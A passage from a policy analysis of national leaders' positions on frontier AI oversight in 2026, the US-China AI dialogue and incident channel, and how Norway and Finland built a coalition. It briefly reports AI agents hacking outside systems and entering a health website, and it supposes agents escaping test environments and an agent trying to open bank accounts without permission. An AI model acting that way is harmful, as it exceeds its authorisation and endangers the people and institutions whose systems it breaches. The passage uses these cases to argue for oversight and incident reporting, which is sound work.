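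This announcement is at level 3, two levels below his treaty proposal. He had not retreated, because his own parliament can pass the law, whereas the treaty depends on Washington and Beijing. But the government had not yet published a draft bill or defined which models the duties would cover, as the law firm Piper Alderman pointed out in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

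Albanese has promoted these standards abroad without breaking with the United States. On 16 November he announced a package with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations that included work on AI safety standards (AAP, *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China*, 2026). Australia had just joined a US-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which Japan and Britain also signed, according to the same report.

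### Canada and Germany

Mark Carney succeeded Justin Trudeau in Canada in March 2025, and Friedrich Merz succeeded Olaf Scholz in Germany that May. Both new leaders signed the September call, which puts them at level 4.

Carney has backed frontier oversight in more than one group of countries. He also signed the Paris Call, and in September he was due to attend a summit on multilateralism at the UN, where Albanese planned to argue that middle powers must play a stronger role. Albanese's ABC interviewer said Canada was also spending $2 billion on computing capacity under national control, which would give it some independence. Supporting international rules is compatible with investing in national AI, since each offers some protection if the other fails.

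Germany signed the Paris summit statement, a level 1 text, in February 2025, when Scholz was chancellor. With Merz's signature on the September call, Germany has now endorsed a level 4 text. But Merz could support testing for frontier models and also want lighter EU rules for the AI that German manufacturers use, without contradicting anything he signed.

### Singapore

Lawrence Wong was the only leader from East or Southeast Asia to sign at launch. He favoured international cooperation because AI's risks cross borders, according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). He also wanted to find practical ways to "bring more countries along", which suggests he saw a group of 20 countries as a beginning.

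The call's request for trusted evaluation fit work that Singapore's AI Safety Institute was already doing. CNA reported that digital minister Josephine Teo was pleased that OpenAI had highlighted the institute in an article on building safety standards. Helping to decide how everyone tests models may be a more realistic way for a small country to gain influence than building them. Wong's signature therefore looks more like an extension of existing policy than a change.

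### India and Japan

India signed the Paris summit statement in February 2025, at level 1, but did not join the September call. It was not generally reluctant to work with other middle powers, since Prime Minister Narendra Modi was due to attend the same multilateralism summit as Carney and Albanese on the day of the launch. Modi gave no public reason for staying out. India may have objected to part of the text or wanted more than a week to consider it.

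In November, after Macron's meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges between countries on assessing AI's risks and mentioned the expertise of Japan's AI safety institute, Libnanews reported. But she stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Japan took part in the meeting but was not among the six states that signed the Paris Call.

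Takaichi's remarks support cooperation at level 2. They may also explain Japan's absence in September, because a leader who wants each state to choose its own approach might be wary of common standards and mandatory testing, but she did not give this as the reason. Britain and Japan both offer their institutes' expertise to other countries while avoiding a commitment to compulsory tests.

### Kenya and South Africa

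William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa reached level 4 by signing the September call. Its passages on access to AI and to trusted evaluation gave both leaders more to gain from signing. Access plausibly mattered to them as much as safety, but they signed the whole text, so their signatures cannot show which part persuaded them.

Some richer countries are also concerned about access. Macron's plea to Trump in June was about access, even though France has its own frontier company, Mistral AI. Unlike the poorer countries, France can afford to pay for an alternative.

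### Testing the explanations against the dates

The incidents of 2026 came too late to have started all of these changes, though they are the most obvious explanation. In June, Macron asked democracies to regulate advanced AI together. Albanese announced mandatory national standards on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face reported its intrusion. The agent had already entered the Australian health website, but the government did not know.

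The incidents explain much of what leaders asked for afterwards. In July, Albanese's standards mainly covered data centres and copyright. By November they included independent evaluation and rapid reporting, the two safeguards most relevant to a breach that had stayed secret for three months. Burnham said the issue had become more prominent since he took office in July, and in November he cited a cyberattack on Britain's welfare department that he believed was carried out with the help of AI tools.

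The July breaches cannot explain why some leaders signed the September call and others did not. News of the breaches reached London, Tokyo and New Delhi as well as Oslo and Canberra, yet Britain, Japan and India did not sign.

In Britain, the change of prime minister has affected the urgency of AI policy more than its content. Burnham has put AI much higher on the agenda than Starmer did, but he declined to sign the September call about two months after taking office, and his November statement is at the same level as Sunak's in 2023. Germany and Canada signed the call under new leaders, but the incidents and the dispute over access to American models also came after those leaders took office, so the dates don't show which of these changes led the two countries to sign.

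Australia and France each changed position under the same leader. Albanese dropped the planned AI law in 2025, then promised mandatory standards in 2026. Macron, president since 2017, moved from a general defence of rules to a text with named commitments.

Concern about dependence on foreign AI fits France and Australia better. The American restriction on Anthropic's models took effect on 12 June, less than a week before Macron's appeal at the G7 and about a month before Albanese's speech. Albanese did not mention the restriction, but he warned that a country "always dependent on someone else" would always be vulnerable. An Australian legal commentary, Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia’s AI Future* (2026), connected the restriction to Australia's dependence, noting that a foreign government could withdraw a model that Australian systems relied on and leave Australia with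 little recourse.

But dependence does not always push a government towards oversight. If Jones is right, Britain stayed close to Washington partly to protect its special access to American models. Fear of losing access can therefore lead one government to demand common rules and another to avoid annoying its supplier. Close ties with the United States do not decide a government's position either, since Australia signed despite belonging to the same intelligence alliance as Britain.

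Dependence also gives leaders a reason to spend money at home, as Macron promised to do, which would not require an international body. Dependence explains why France and Australia wanted more control over AI by mid-2026, but the incidents better explain why that control came to include outside tests and incident reports. Neither explains Wong's signature for Singapore, which continued work already under way. Kenya and South Africa each signed only once, which is too little evidence to show that either country changed its position.

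### Positions and support levels

A leader's later entry can have a lower grade than an earlier one even if the leader has not withdrawn the earlier position. Starmer's refusal to sign the text in Paris has no grade, because rejecting a text doesn't show what he would support instead.

| Country | Leader | Date | Position | Support level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Rishi Sunak | November 2023 | Voluntary agreement with companies on testing | 2 |
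| United Kingdom | Keir Starmer | 2024 | Manifesto promise of binding regulation | 3 |
| United Kingdom | Andy Burnham | September 2026 | "Sweet spot" between alarm and unguarded adoption | 1 |
| United Kingdom | Andy Burnham | November 2026 | International agreement on human control, with independent checks | 2 |
| France | Emmanuel Macron | February 2025 | Rules and international governance in general | 1 |
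| France | Emmanuel Macron | June 2026 | Joint regulation by democracies, starting with agency cooperation | 2 |
| France | Emmanuel Macron | November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety | 2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | September 2026 | September call | 4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety | 2 |
| Australia | Anthony Albanese | 2025 | Existing laws and voluntary standards | 2 |
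| Australia | Anthony Albanese | 15 July 2026 | Mandatory national standards, without tests for frontier models | 1 |
| Australia | Anthony Albanese | 20 September 2026 | US-China agreement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 5 |
| Australia | Anthony Albanese | 21 September 2026 | September call | 4 |
| Australia | Anthony Albanese | 10 November 2026 | Mandatory evaluation and incident reporting | 3 |
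| Germany | Olaf Scholz | February 2025 | Paris summit statement | 1 |
| Germany | Friedrich Merz | September 2026 | September call | 4 |
| Singapore | Lawrence Wong | September 2026 | September call | 4 |
| India | Narendra Modi | February 2025 | Paris summit statement | 1 |
| Japan | Sanae Takaichi | November 2026 | More exchanges on assessing risk, with different national approaches | 2 |
| Kenya | William Ruto | September 2026 | September call | 4 |
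| South Africa | Cyril Ramaphosa | September 2026 | September call | 4 |

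## Where do the leaders of the United States and China stand?

Neither Donald Trump nor Xi Jinping signed the September call, but their positions differ. Trump rejects international control of AI, although his government has taken voluntary pledges from American companies and begun talks with Beijing about AI incidents. Xi has supported global rules since 2023, and China has founded an international AI organisation. Neither leader has agreed to let outsiders check his country's models.

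### From Biden to Trump

Joe Biden relied mainly on voluntary measures. By July 2024, his government's AI Safety Institute had written guidelines to help leading developers prevent misuse of their models, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet: Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). This was level 2 on the support scale. His executive order of October 2023 was stricter. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, though they did not have to pass a test before release. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

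JD Vance, his vice-president, explained the new policy at the Paris AI summit three weeks later. He told the other leaders that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The United States then declined to sign the summit's closing statement. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that his country rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. He made much the same argument at the UN a year later, two days after the launch of the September call.

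By then Trump was making the case himself, more bluntly. In September 2026 he called fears about AI safety a "hoax", said a strong president was the only guardrail the country needed, and ruled out putting on the "brakes". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that on 24 September, hours before meeting Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" The Department of Justice (DOJ) prosecutes people and companies for breaking existing laws, but it has no routine part in testing models before release. These statements belong at level 0.

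Trump's language on AI softened in November. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China, he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but conceded that the technology had "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The next day he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* that Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as the rules did not destroy trillions of dollars of value.

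He named no measure, so these remarks reach only level 1. They were still a noticeable change from two months earlier, when he had dismissed the subject. Pressure at home may have contributed. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) pointed out that technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and that voters from both parties had opposed the unchecked growth of data centres in the midterm elections.

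### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after he named the Justice Department as his guardrail, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is his preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies that day to use it.) Six executives signed with him: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company committed itself to four steps:

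1. Monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the authority to check that these controls work and to have problems fixed.
3. Bring in an independent auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. Set up an independent committee of its board to oversee the process and receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

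The third step resembles the September call's request for independent evaluation, but the auditor checks whether a company's controls work, which is narrower than testing the model. The companies also did not promise to complete any test before release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the document does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, so two auditors could approve two companies by different standards. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four steps requires anyone to share the findings with the government or the public.

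Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* that it is not legally enforceable and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories left open turning the steps into law "over time". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei described the Accord as "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Accord, which belongs at level 2, supports both readings because its text allows for legislation without promising any.

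The second step could fail if an internal team finds a problem but can't persuade the company's executives to act. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. Under the Accord, the team could take the problem to the board committee. This is an improvement if the committee is willing to overrule the executives, but outsiders would have no way of knowing whether it had done so.

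Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, Hindustan Times reported, but he did not name members or explain what it would do. On 4 October he appointed Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force". The appointment put one official in charge of the subject but did not make the Accord legally binding.

### Why Washington rejects global oversight but seeks pledges and talks

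Roytburg concluded from the September meetings that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy "don't fully line up". Trump did say he wanted no change to AI policy in the same week that his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was proposing a new arrangement with China. But much of the policy is consistent if its aim is to keep decisions about American AI in Washington.

A company pledge leaves the company in charge, and the president can ask for more later. A channel with Beijing would give China information about some incidents but no say over American models. An international body with real powers would give other governments a say, which Trump rejects.

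Trump is permissive about safety testing, but he accepts strong controls on who may use American technology when his own government applies them. In June his government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. On 16 November it restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese organisations had been renting through data centres abroad. Four days later Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres in other countries, according to KJZZ.

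The best argument for this position begins with the race against China. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters in November. If he is right, a rule that slowed American companies more than Chinese ones could leave the United States worse off than no rule. A global body would have to show that it could catch a Chinese laboratory that cheated, and the leaders behind the September call did not explain how theirs would.

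Bessent also told CNBC that Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He saw no conflict between this race and an agreement with China on keeping humans involved in military decisions, a view that allows the two countries to agree on particular dangers while they continue to compete.

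The main objection is that a lead over China does not protect the United States from accidents in its own laboratories. Bessent was wrong to claim that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", because OpenAI's models carried out the July intrusion at Hugging Face. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that the safeguards of closed American models had stopped his team from using them for defence, so it had used an open Chinese model instead. If competition leads companies to rush testing, staying ahead could make such accidents more likely.

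The difficulty of verification is a good reason to be wary of a treaty today, but a weaker reason to oppose work on verification, which is part of what the September call asked governments to explore.

### China's support for global rules

Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, which supported discussions within the UN about an international institution to govern AI. This was a level 4 position, almost three years before the September call for something similar. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang, China's head of government, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. China presented the new body as a complement to the UN, which it wanted to remain the main channel for AI governance.

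According to Roytburg, China launched the organisation in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) that Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the Shanghai conference that month.

The organisation began with more countries than the 20 behind the September call, but a government could join for access to AI without taking any view on frontier oversight. China presented the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI, so that a few American companies would not dominate the technology. Sharing a model does not oblige its developer to let anyone test it.

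Pakistan, a founding member, explained the concern about access at the Security Council in September. It argued that governments must not turn safety measures into "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg read this as criticism of American export controls on chips or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones.

China's strongest argument for global rules is that every country will live with the effects of frontier AI, and nearly every country has a seat at the UN. If the countries with the leading companies write the rules among themselves, they could make their advantage permanent in the name of safety. The US restriction in June showed that a government can withdraw a model overnight from everyone abroad who relies on it. Open models, which anyone can download and run, reduce that risk, and Delangue's experience suggests that defenders need them too.

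Xi often says that AI must stay "under human control", but he has not attached a checkable commitment to the phrase. At the White House on 24 September, he said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure this, and he repeated the point in Shenzhen in November. China's foreign ministry did not describe any specific safety mechanism in its account of that meeting, according to EconoTimes.

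China would also gain from the rules it prefers. Looser chip controls would help its companies catch up, and they were among Xi's main requests in September. This interest does not make the argument about access wrong, but it makes his support for global rules weak evidence of how much oversight he would accept at home. He could offer better evidence by letting foreign evaluators examine a leading Chinese model before release.

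### Why China did not sign the September call

China's government gave no public reason for staying out. The call's request to explore an international institution probably was not the obstacle, because Xi had supported much the same idea since 2023.

China may have been reluctant to sign because of who wrote the call. It had launched its own organisation two months earlier, and signing would have strengthened a European initiative in which it had no leading role. Beijing could also reasonably have expected Western institutes to have a large influence on which evaluators counted as "qualified", a question the call leaves open. And although the leaders behind the call wanted wider access to AI's benefits, they did not criticise export controls.

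Timing may also explain why China did not sign at the launch. Xi arrived in the United States two days later, on 23 September, hoping to persuade Trump to relax the chip controls. Signing that week would have publicly aligned China with a proposal that Trump opposed. But this could explain only the initial absence, because the leaders left the call open for later signatures.

### Talks between the two governments

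American and Chinese leaders had reached one understanding about AI before Trump returned to office. At the APEC summit in Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding covered only that decision, which neither president wanted to hand to a machine, so it was probably easy to accept. They did not set up a way to verify it.

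The Trump administration began its own talks in September 2026, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other about AI incidents that affected national security. Roytburg reported that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the countries' first dialogue on AI. However, officials from both countries had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden.

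After the Washington summit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for regular discussion of the technology's risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November. It also announced a separate emergency channel for communicating about incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

The two sides have described their agreements differently:

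| Date (2026) | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September | Trump: China also wants to leave AI "exactly where it is" | Xi: AI must always develop under human control |
| 25–28 September | White House: a dialogue, an incident channel and an agreed term, "super intelligence" | The dialogue is an "important pathway" for advancing AI |
| 19–20 November | Bessent: humans must take part in military decisions. Trump: "joint guardrails" | Xi: the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

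Trump's claim of 24 September is the hardest to reconcile with what Xi said. Speaking beside him a few hours later, Xi emphasised responsibility and control, which conflicts with wanting to leave AI alone. In the following days, the two governments differed mostly in emphasis. The Chinese phrase in the table, from the headline of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), presents the dialogue as a way to develop the technology, whereas the White House also announced arrangements for when it goes wrong.

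It is unclear whether the two governments have agreed even on what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed on "super intelligence", but Chinese state media still wrote "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's words in November (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The name matters little, but if the two governments describe a choice of words differently, neither one's account is enough to establish what they have agreed on more difficult issues.

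### How the incident channel might work

The White House did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

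His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. Governments might find it easier to report an accident, because reporting an attack could reveal how they had detected it. She said that if an incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons, the warning should reach both leaders quickly.

The July breaches would have met Triolo's threshold if a target had been in China, but they might not have met Chan's, which depends on the damage done. A low threshold would give each government earlier warnings and more practice with the channel, but also more chances to learn about the other's weaknesses. Triolo warned that the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

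Triolo also noted that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, which the two leaders cannot create between themselves. The White House Accord does not require such reports. If the health website that OpenAI's agent entered in June had been Chinese rather than Australian, and OpenAI had taken as long to tell Washington as it took to tell Australia, the American government would have had nothing to pass on through the channel for months.

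An effective channel would therefore require the Trump administration to impose a rule on American companies, which it has so far avoided doing. The reporting duty could be set by American law and enforced by an American agency, so it would not conflict with Trump's objection to global control.

### What happened in November

The two governments did discuss AI again before the end of November. On 11 November, Russian state news agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent had announced the dialogue. He said the two countries were setting up the direct channel and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging methods is a voluntary measure, so his statement was at level 2, higher than anything Trump himself had said about working with China.

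Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They discussed AI along with trade, Iran and Taiwan. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. If they did not, the promised exchange consisted only of the presidents' discussion of AI at this meeting.

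The most specific result was the understanding on military AI, which Bessent described in three different ways on CNBC the next day. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should be "launched" without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the last might cover only the order to begin an operation, after which machines could choose every target.

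VOA reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned the understanding. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

It covers far more than the nuclear understanding of 2024 but is much harder to define. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, and the human "involved" might do little more than approve them. The United States has similar ambitions. On 30 September its secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd.

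Trump's "joint guardrails" were even vaguer, because he did not say what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. China pledged greater cooperation on AI in its own account of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, so at least the general intention appears mutual.

The dispute over chips makes that intention hard to interpret. China threatened countermeasures after the American restrictions of 16 November. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Beijing needed to stop the "spiral" of export controls and saw Trump as its best option. Xi gives up little by agreeing with Trump about AI safety, and doing so may help preserve the relationship. Trump can present the agreement as a success from a trip that KJZZ judged to have produced few concrete changes.

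Experts disagreed about how much to expect. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, thought the September agreements might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic first goal was for the two countries to discuss how each saw the risks. They have probably met that goal, since they have now discussed AI risks at two summits. McGuire's doubts look more relevant to oversight, because nothing the two governments have announced would let anyone outside a developer check a model.

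Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne. A list of the incidents each side must report, and a named office in each capital to receive the reports, would be better evidence of progress than another statement about human control.

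## How does a small group of governments turn a joint statement into a coalition?

A joint statement records what leaders could agree on at one moment. To become a coalition, they have to meet again, divide up the work and eventually negotiate a treaty or build something together. By early December 2026, Norway and Finland were about halfway to turning the September call into a coalition. They had gained supporters, held a leaders' meeting and announced expert talks, but they had not announced a negotiation or a joint project.

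Two coalitions that began small wrote treaties on landmines and cluster munitions without the United States or China, each in 15 months or less. A group of leaders who called for a pandemic treaty in 2021 waited more than four years for one.

### The steps

Organisers of a coalition usually take eight steps. At each step, they have to choose between a stronger text and more signatories, because each added demand gives some government a reason to stay out.

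1. One or two governments take the initiative. A government with firm views tends to aim for a stronger text, while one with few enemies can recruit more widely.
2. They form a core group, the few governments that draft a text, recruit others and run the process. Like-minded governments can agree on more, but a group from several regions finds it easier to persuade the rest of the world.
3. The core group writes a short text. Precise duties and deadlines make it stronger, whereas more leaders can sign general wording.
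4. They launch it at a gathering where leaders already meet. The date forces governments to decide, but it leaves little time to negotiate, so the organisers tend to drop whatever is in dispute.
5. They leave the list open. Each newcomer adds weight, but organisers who want to strengthen the text later have one more government to persuade.
6. They hold a follow-up meeting. If only signatories attend, they can discuss how to carry out the text. Inviting doubters may win some of them over, at the price of reopening the question of whether to act at all.
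7. Experts work out the details. A small group can write a demanding standard quickly, though governments outside the group may refuse to adopt it.
8. Governments negotiate a treaty or start a pilot. If a treaty needs everyone's agreement, all the countries stay in the room but each has a veto. A pilot can start with volunteers, who bind nobody else.

### How Norway and Finland gathered support

Norway had experience of this kind of diplomacy. It hosted the final negotiations on the landmine treaty in 1997 and started the campaign against cluster munitions ten years later.

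Støre and Stubb did not announce a wider core group for the September call. Canada was the closest to being a third member. In March 2026 Canadian and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore work on frontier models with safety as "a foundational design principle", according to their joint statement (Norwegian Government, 2026). Their governments had therefore been discussing the subject for at least six months when Carney answered Støre's message within ten minutes. Carney also had his own idea, a global body for "technological stability" that would help set rules and limits, reporter.gr reported. But Norway and Finland hosted the October meeting without him.

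Two rich Nordic countries leading a coalition are at a disadvantage in recruiting governments from other regions. The core group on cluster munitions included Norway, Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, but also Mexico and Peru, which could recruit their Latin American neighbours. The September call had no Latin American signatories when it launched. Giving Kenya or Singapore a share in running the process would also help to counter the suspicion that rich countries want to write the rules for everyone else.

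The organisers launched their text at the UN General Assembly, three days before Trump met Xi in Washington. Stubb argued that guardrails would benefit both China and the United States, according to DCNews. The timing brought publicity but left the text less precise.

The open list had drawn endorsements from the leaders of 11 more countries by 28 October, including Cyprus, France, Sierra Leone and Switzerland, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. That brought the total to 31 countries and the European Commission. The Turkish foreign ministry counted 30 countries on 22 October, as reported in Sabah's *Bakan Fidan, "Sınır Yapay Zeka Modellerinin Kontrolü" toplantısına katıldı* (2026), which is consistent with the later total if one country joined in between.

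France, home of Mistral AI, is the most important newcomer The Straits Times named. Its endorsement raises Macron to level 4 on the support scale, whereas his own Paris Call rated level 2.

Critics can easily dismiss a text that is easy to sign. *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) reported that the Norwegian professor Morten Goodwin said, a week after the launch, that the call had no real power. He is right, but the same was true of the declaration that began the cluster munitions campaign in February 2007. The governments behind that declaration, however, promised to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2008 and said what it would prohibit. The September call contains no such promise, so a government can support it indefinitely without having to negotiate.

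### The meeting of 28 October

Støre and Stubb held the first follow-up meeting online. The Norwegian government counted leaders from 31 countries, according to Cotidianul, while The Straits Times reported 22 countries and the European Commission. As a host, the Norwegian government was in the best position to know how many countries attended, though "leaders" is a loose description, since Romania and Türkiye sent their foreign ministers.

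The participants discussed cooperation on managing risks, ways to build trust in the safety of frontier models, and common rules. Sabah added that they talked about working with existing UN mechanisms.

Støre and Stubb issued a joint statement afterwards. Støre said there had been a consensus that governments could not ignore the warnings about AI's potential risks. Cotidianul, citing the Norwegian government, reported that experts from interested countries would next study how to make AI use safer and discuss possible international mechanisms.

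The consensus adds little because the signatories had already said in September that governments must act, but the expert work is new. Because it is limited to interested countries, reluctant governments cannot delay it, but they will also have no duty to accept the results. The hosts' announcement, as relayed, set no deadline for the experts, so their work could stall, just as the call itself could.

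Some ministers suggested what the experts might do. Romania's minister offered his country's expertise to "thematic groups", which suggests that the organisers plan to divide the work by subject. Sabah reported that Türkiye's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, proposed opening the existing international network of AI safety and evaluation institutes to every willing country, writing voluntary guidelines for critical areas, and having countries recognise one another's safety evaluations.

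Under mutual recognition, Türkiye, for example, could rely on a model evaluation by Singapore's institute instead of repeating the work. Countries without an institute would benefit most, and companies would avoid dozens of separate tests. But a company could take its model to the least demanding evaluator and use the result everywhere. To prevent this, governments would first have to agree on a minimum standard for evaluations, which voluntary guidelines could not guarantee.

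### Wong's incident-reporting pilot

Wong made the most developed proposal at the meeting. He suggested that interested countries and other parties start a small pilot for sharing reports of AI incidents, including near misses (failures that could have caused harm but did not).

He took the idea from aviation. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, governments investigate accidents and serious incidents to prevent more of them rather than to assign blame. Many countries also have confidential schemes for reporting smaller events. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers have sent such reports to NASA since 1976. NASA removes the names before it publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional mistake that someone reports promptly, so people have a reason to admit errors that nobody else noticed.

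Participants in Wong's pilot would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share about each. They would then work out how to collect and exchange that information securely. Once they knew what worked, they could consider a wider framework, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

The common categories make it easier to connect similar incidents in different countries. Suppose a bank in Singapore asks an AI agent to prepare a report, and the agent tries to get into customer accounts it has no permission to open. The bank's security system blocks it and nobody is harmed. The law may not require the bank to tell anyone. If a hospital in Norway has a similar incident with the same model, and both record an attempt to gain unauthorised access, someone comparing the reports can see that the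 model has a problem. They may miss the connection if one files it as a software fault and the other as a cyberattack.

These reports would come from users, which is the most original part of the proposal. Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments, businesses and other organisations also see serious failures. He wanted their lessons to be shared while respecting legitimate security and commercial concerns, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. Nearly every government that signed the September call has users of frontier AI, so those governments could contribute to the pilot without waiting for the companies.

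User reports would still miss incidents that stay inside a developer's systems. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion because it was the target. If the agents had escaped from one of OpenAI's closed test environments into another, no outside user would have seen it. Users may also not be able to tell a dangerous ability from an ordinary malfunction, because only the developer has the full record of what the model did. The pilot could reveal patterns, but to explain them governments would need the developers' cooperation or a law requiring it.

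Participation would be voluntary, which puts the proposal at level 2. Wong also advised against starting with an "elaborate new international architecture". This is more cautious than the September call's request to explore an international institution, and than Stubb's preference for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The two approaches need not conflict. After a two-year pilot, its members would have evidence about which incidents an institution should handle. But governments could also cite a successful pilot as a reason not to create anything stronger.

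Finland and Estonia have since asked for EU measures to respond to serious AI incidents, before the first European Council meeting devoted to AI, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. An EU scheme could become part of a wider exchange if its categories were compatible with the pilot's.

### Working with a government outside the list

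The United Kingdom had not signed the September call, but Norway worked with it separately. Burnham met Støre in Liverpool on 27 September, six days after the call's launch. According to the British government's account, *PM meeting with Prime Minister Støre of Norway* (2026), they discussed the international cooperation needed to deal with rapidly developing technology.

On 12 November the UK and Norwegian ministers for AI and digitalisation signed a joint statement of intent. It covers six areas, most of them unrelated to oversight, including computing infrastructure, defence and research policy. The part most relevant to frontier AI is the planned cooperation between the UK AI Security Institute and AI Norway, which would share what they know about the abilities and risks of advanced systems. The two countries' cybersecurity agencies would also take part.

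According to the Cabinet Office, the statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and any cooperation depends on available resources. It does not mention the September call. Its list of projects begins with the same sentence as the Canadian-Norwegian statement of March, in which ministers "committed to explore collaboration", so it was partly a routine document rather than a special effort to win Britain over.

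Even so, it is more practical than the September call in one respect, because it names the bodies that would exchange knowledge and the ministry in each country that would coordinate the work. Britain can share its expertise without endorsing mandatory testing, and Norway gains access to one of the most experienced AI institutes. What Norway learns could also help the expert groups, if Britain lets Norway share it.

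Working with non-signatories is risky for the organisers, because a government that can get the practical benefits without signing has less reason to sign. In Britain's case the risk seems worthwhile, because the signatories need people who know how to test frontier models more than they need another signature. Britain is now also recruiting among the signatories of the September call. Elbalad.news reported that Carney welcomed Burnham's plans for an international effort on AI safety and said Canada was ready to work with Britain on them.

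### Four earlier coalitions

The table compares four earlier efforts. Months run from the public start of each effort to an agreed text, except for the Christchurch Call, where they run from the attack that prompted it.

| Effort | Starters | Months to a text | Members | Great powers absent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa landmine treaty (1997) | Canada, with a core group including Austria, Norway and South Africa | 11 | About 160 states | United States, China, Russia | Binding ban; members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines |
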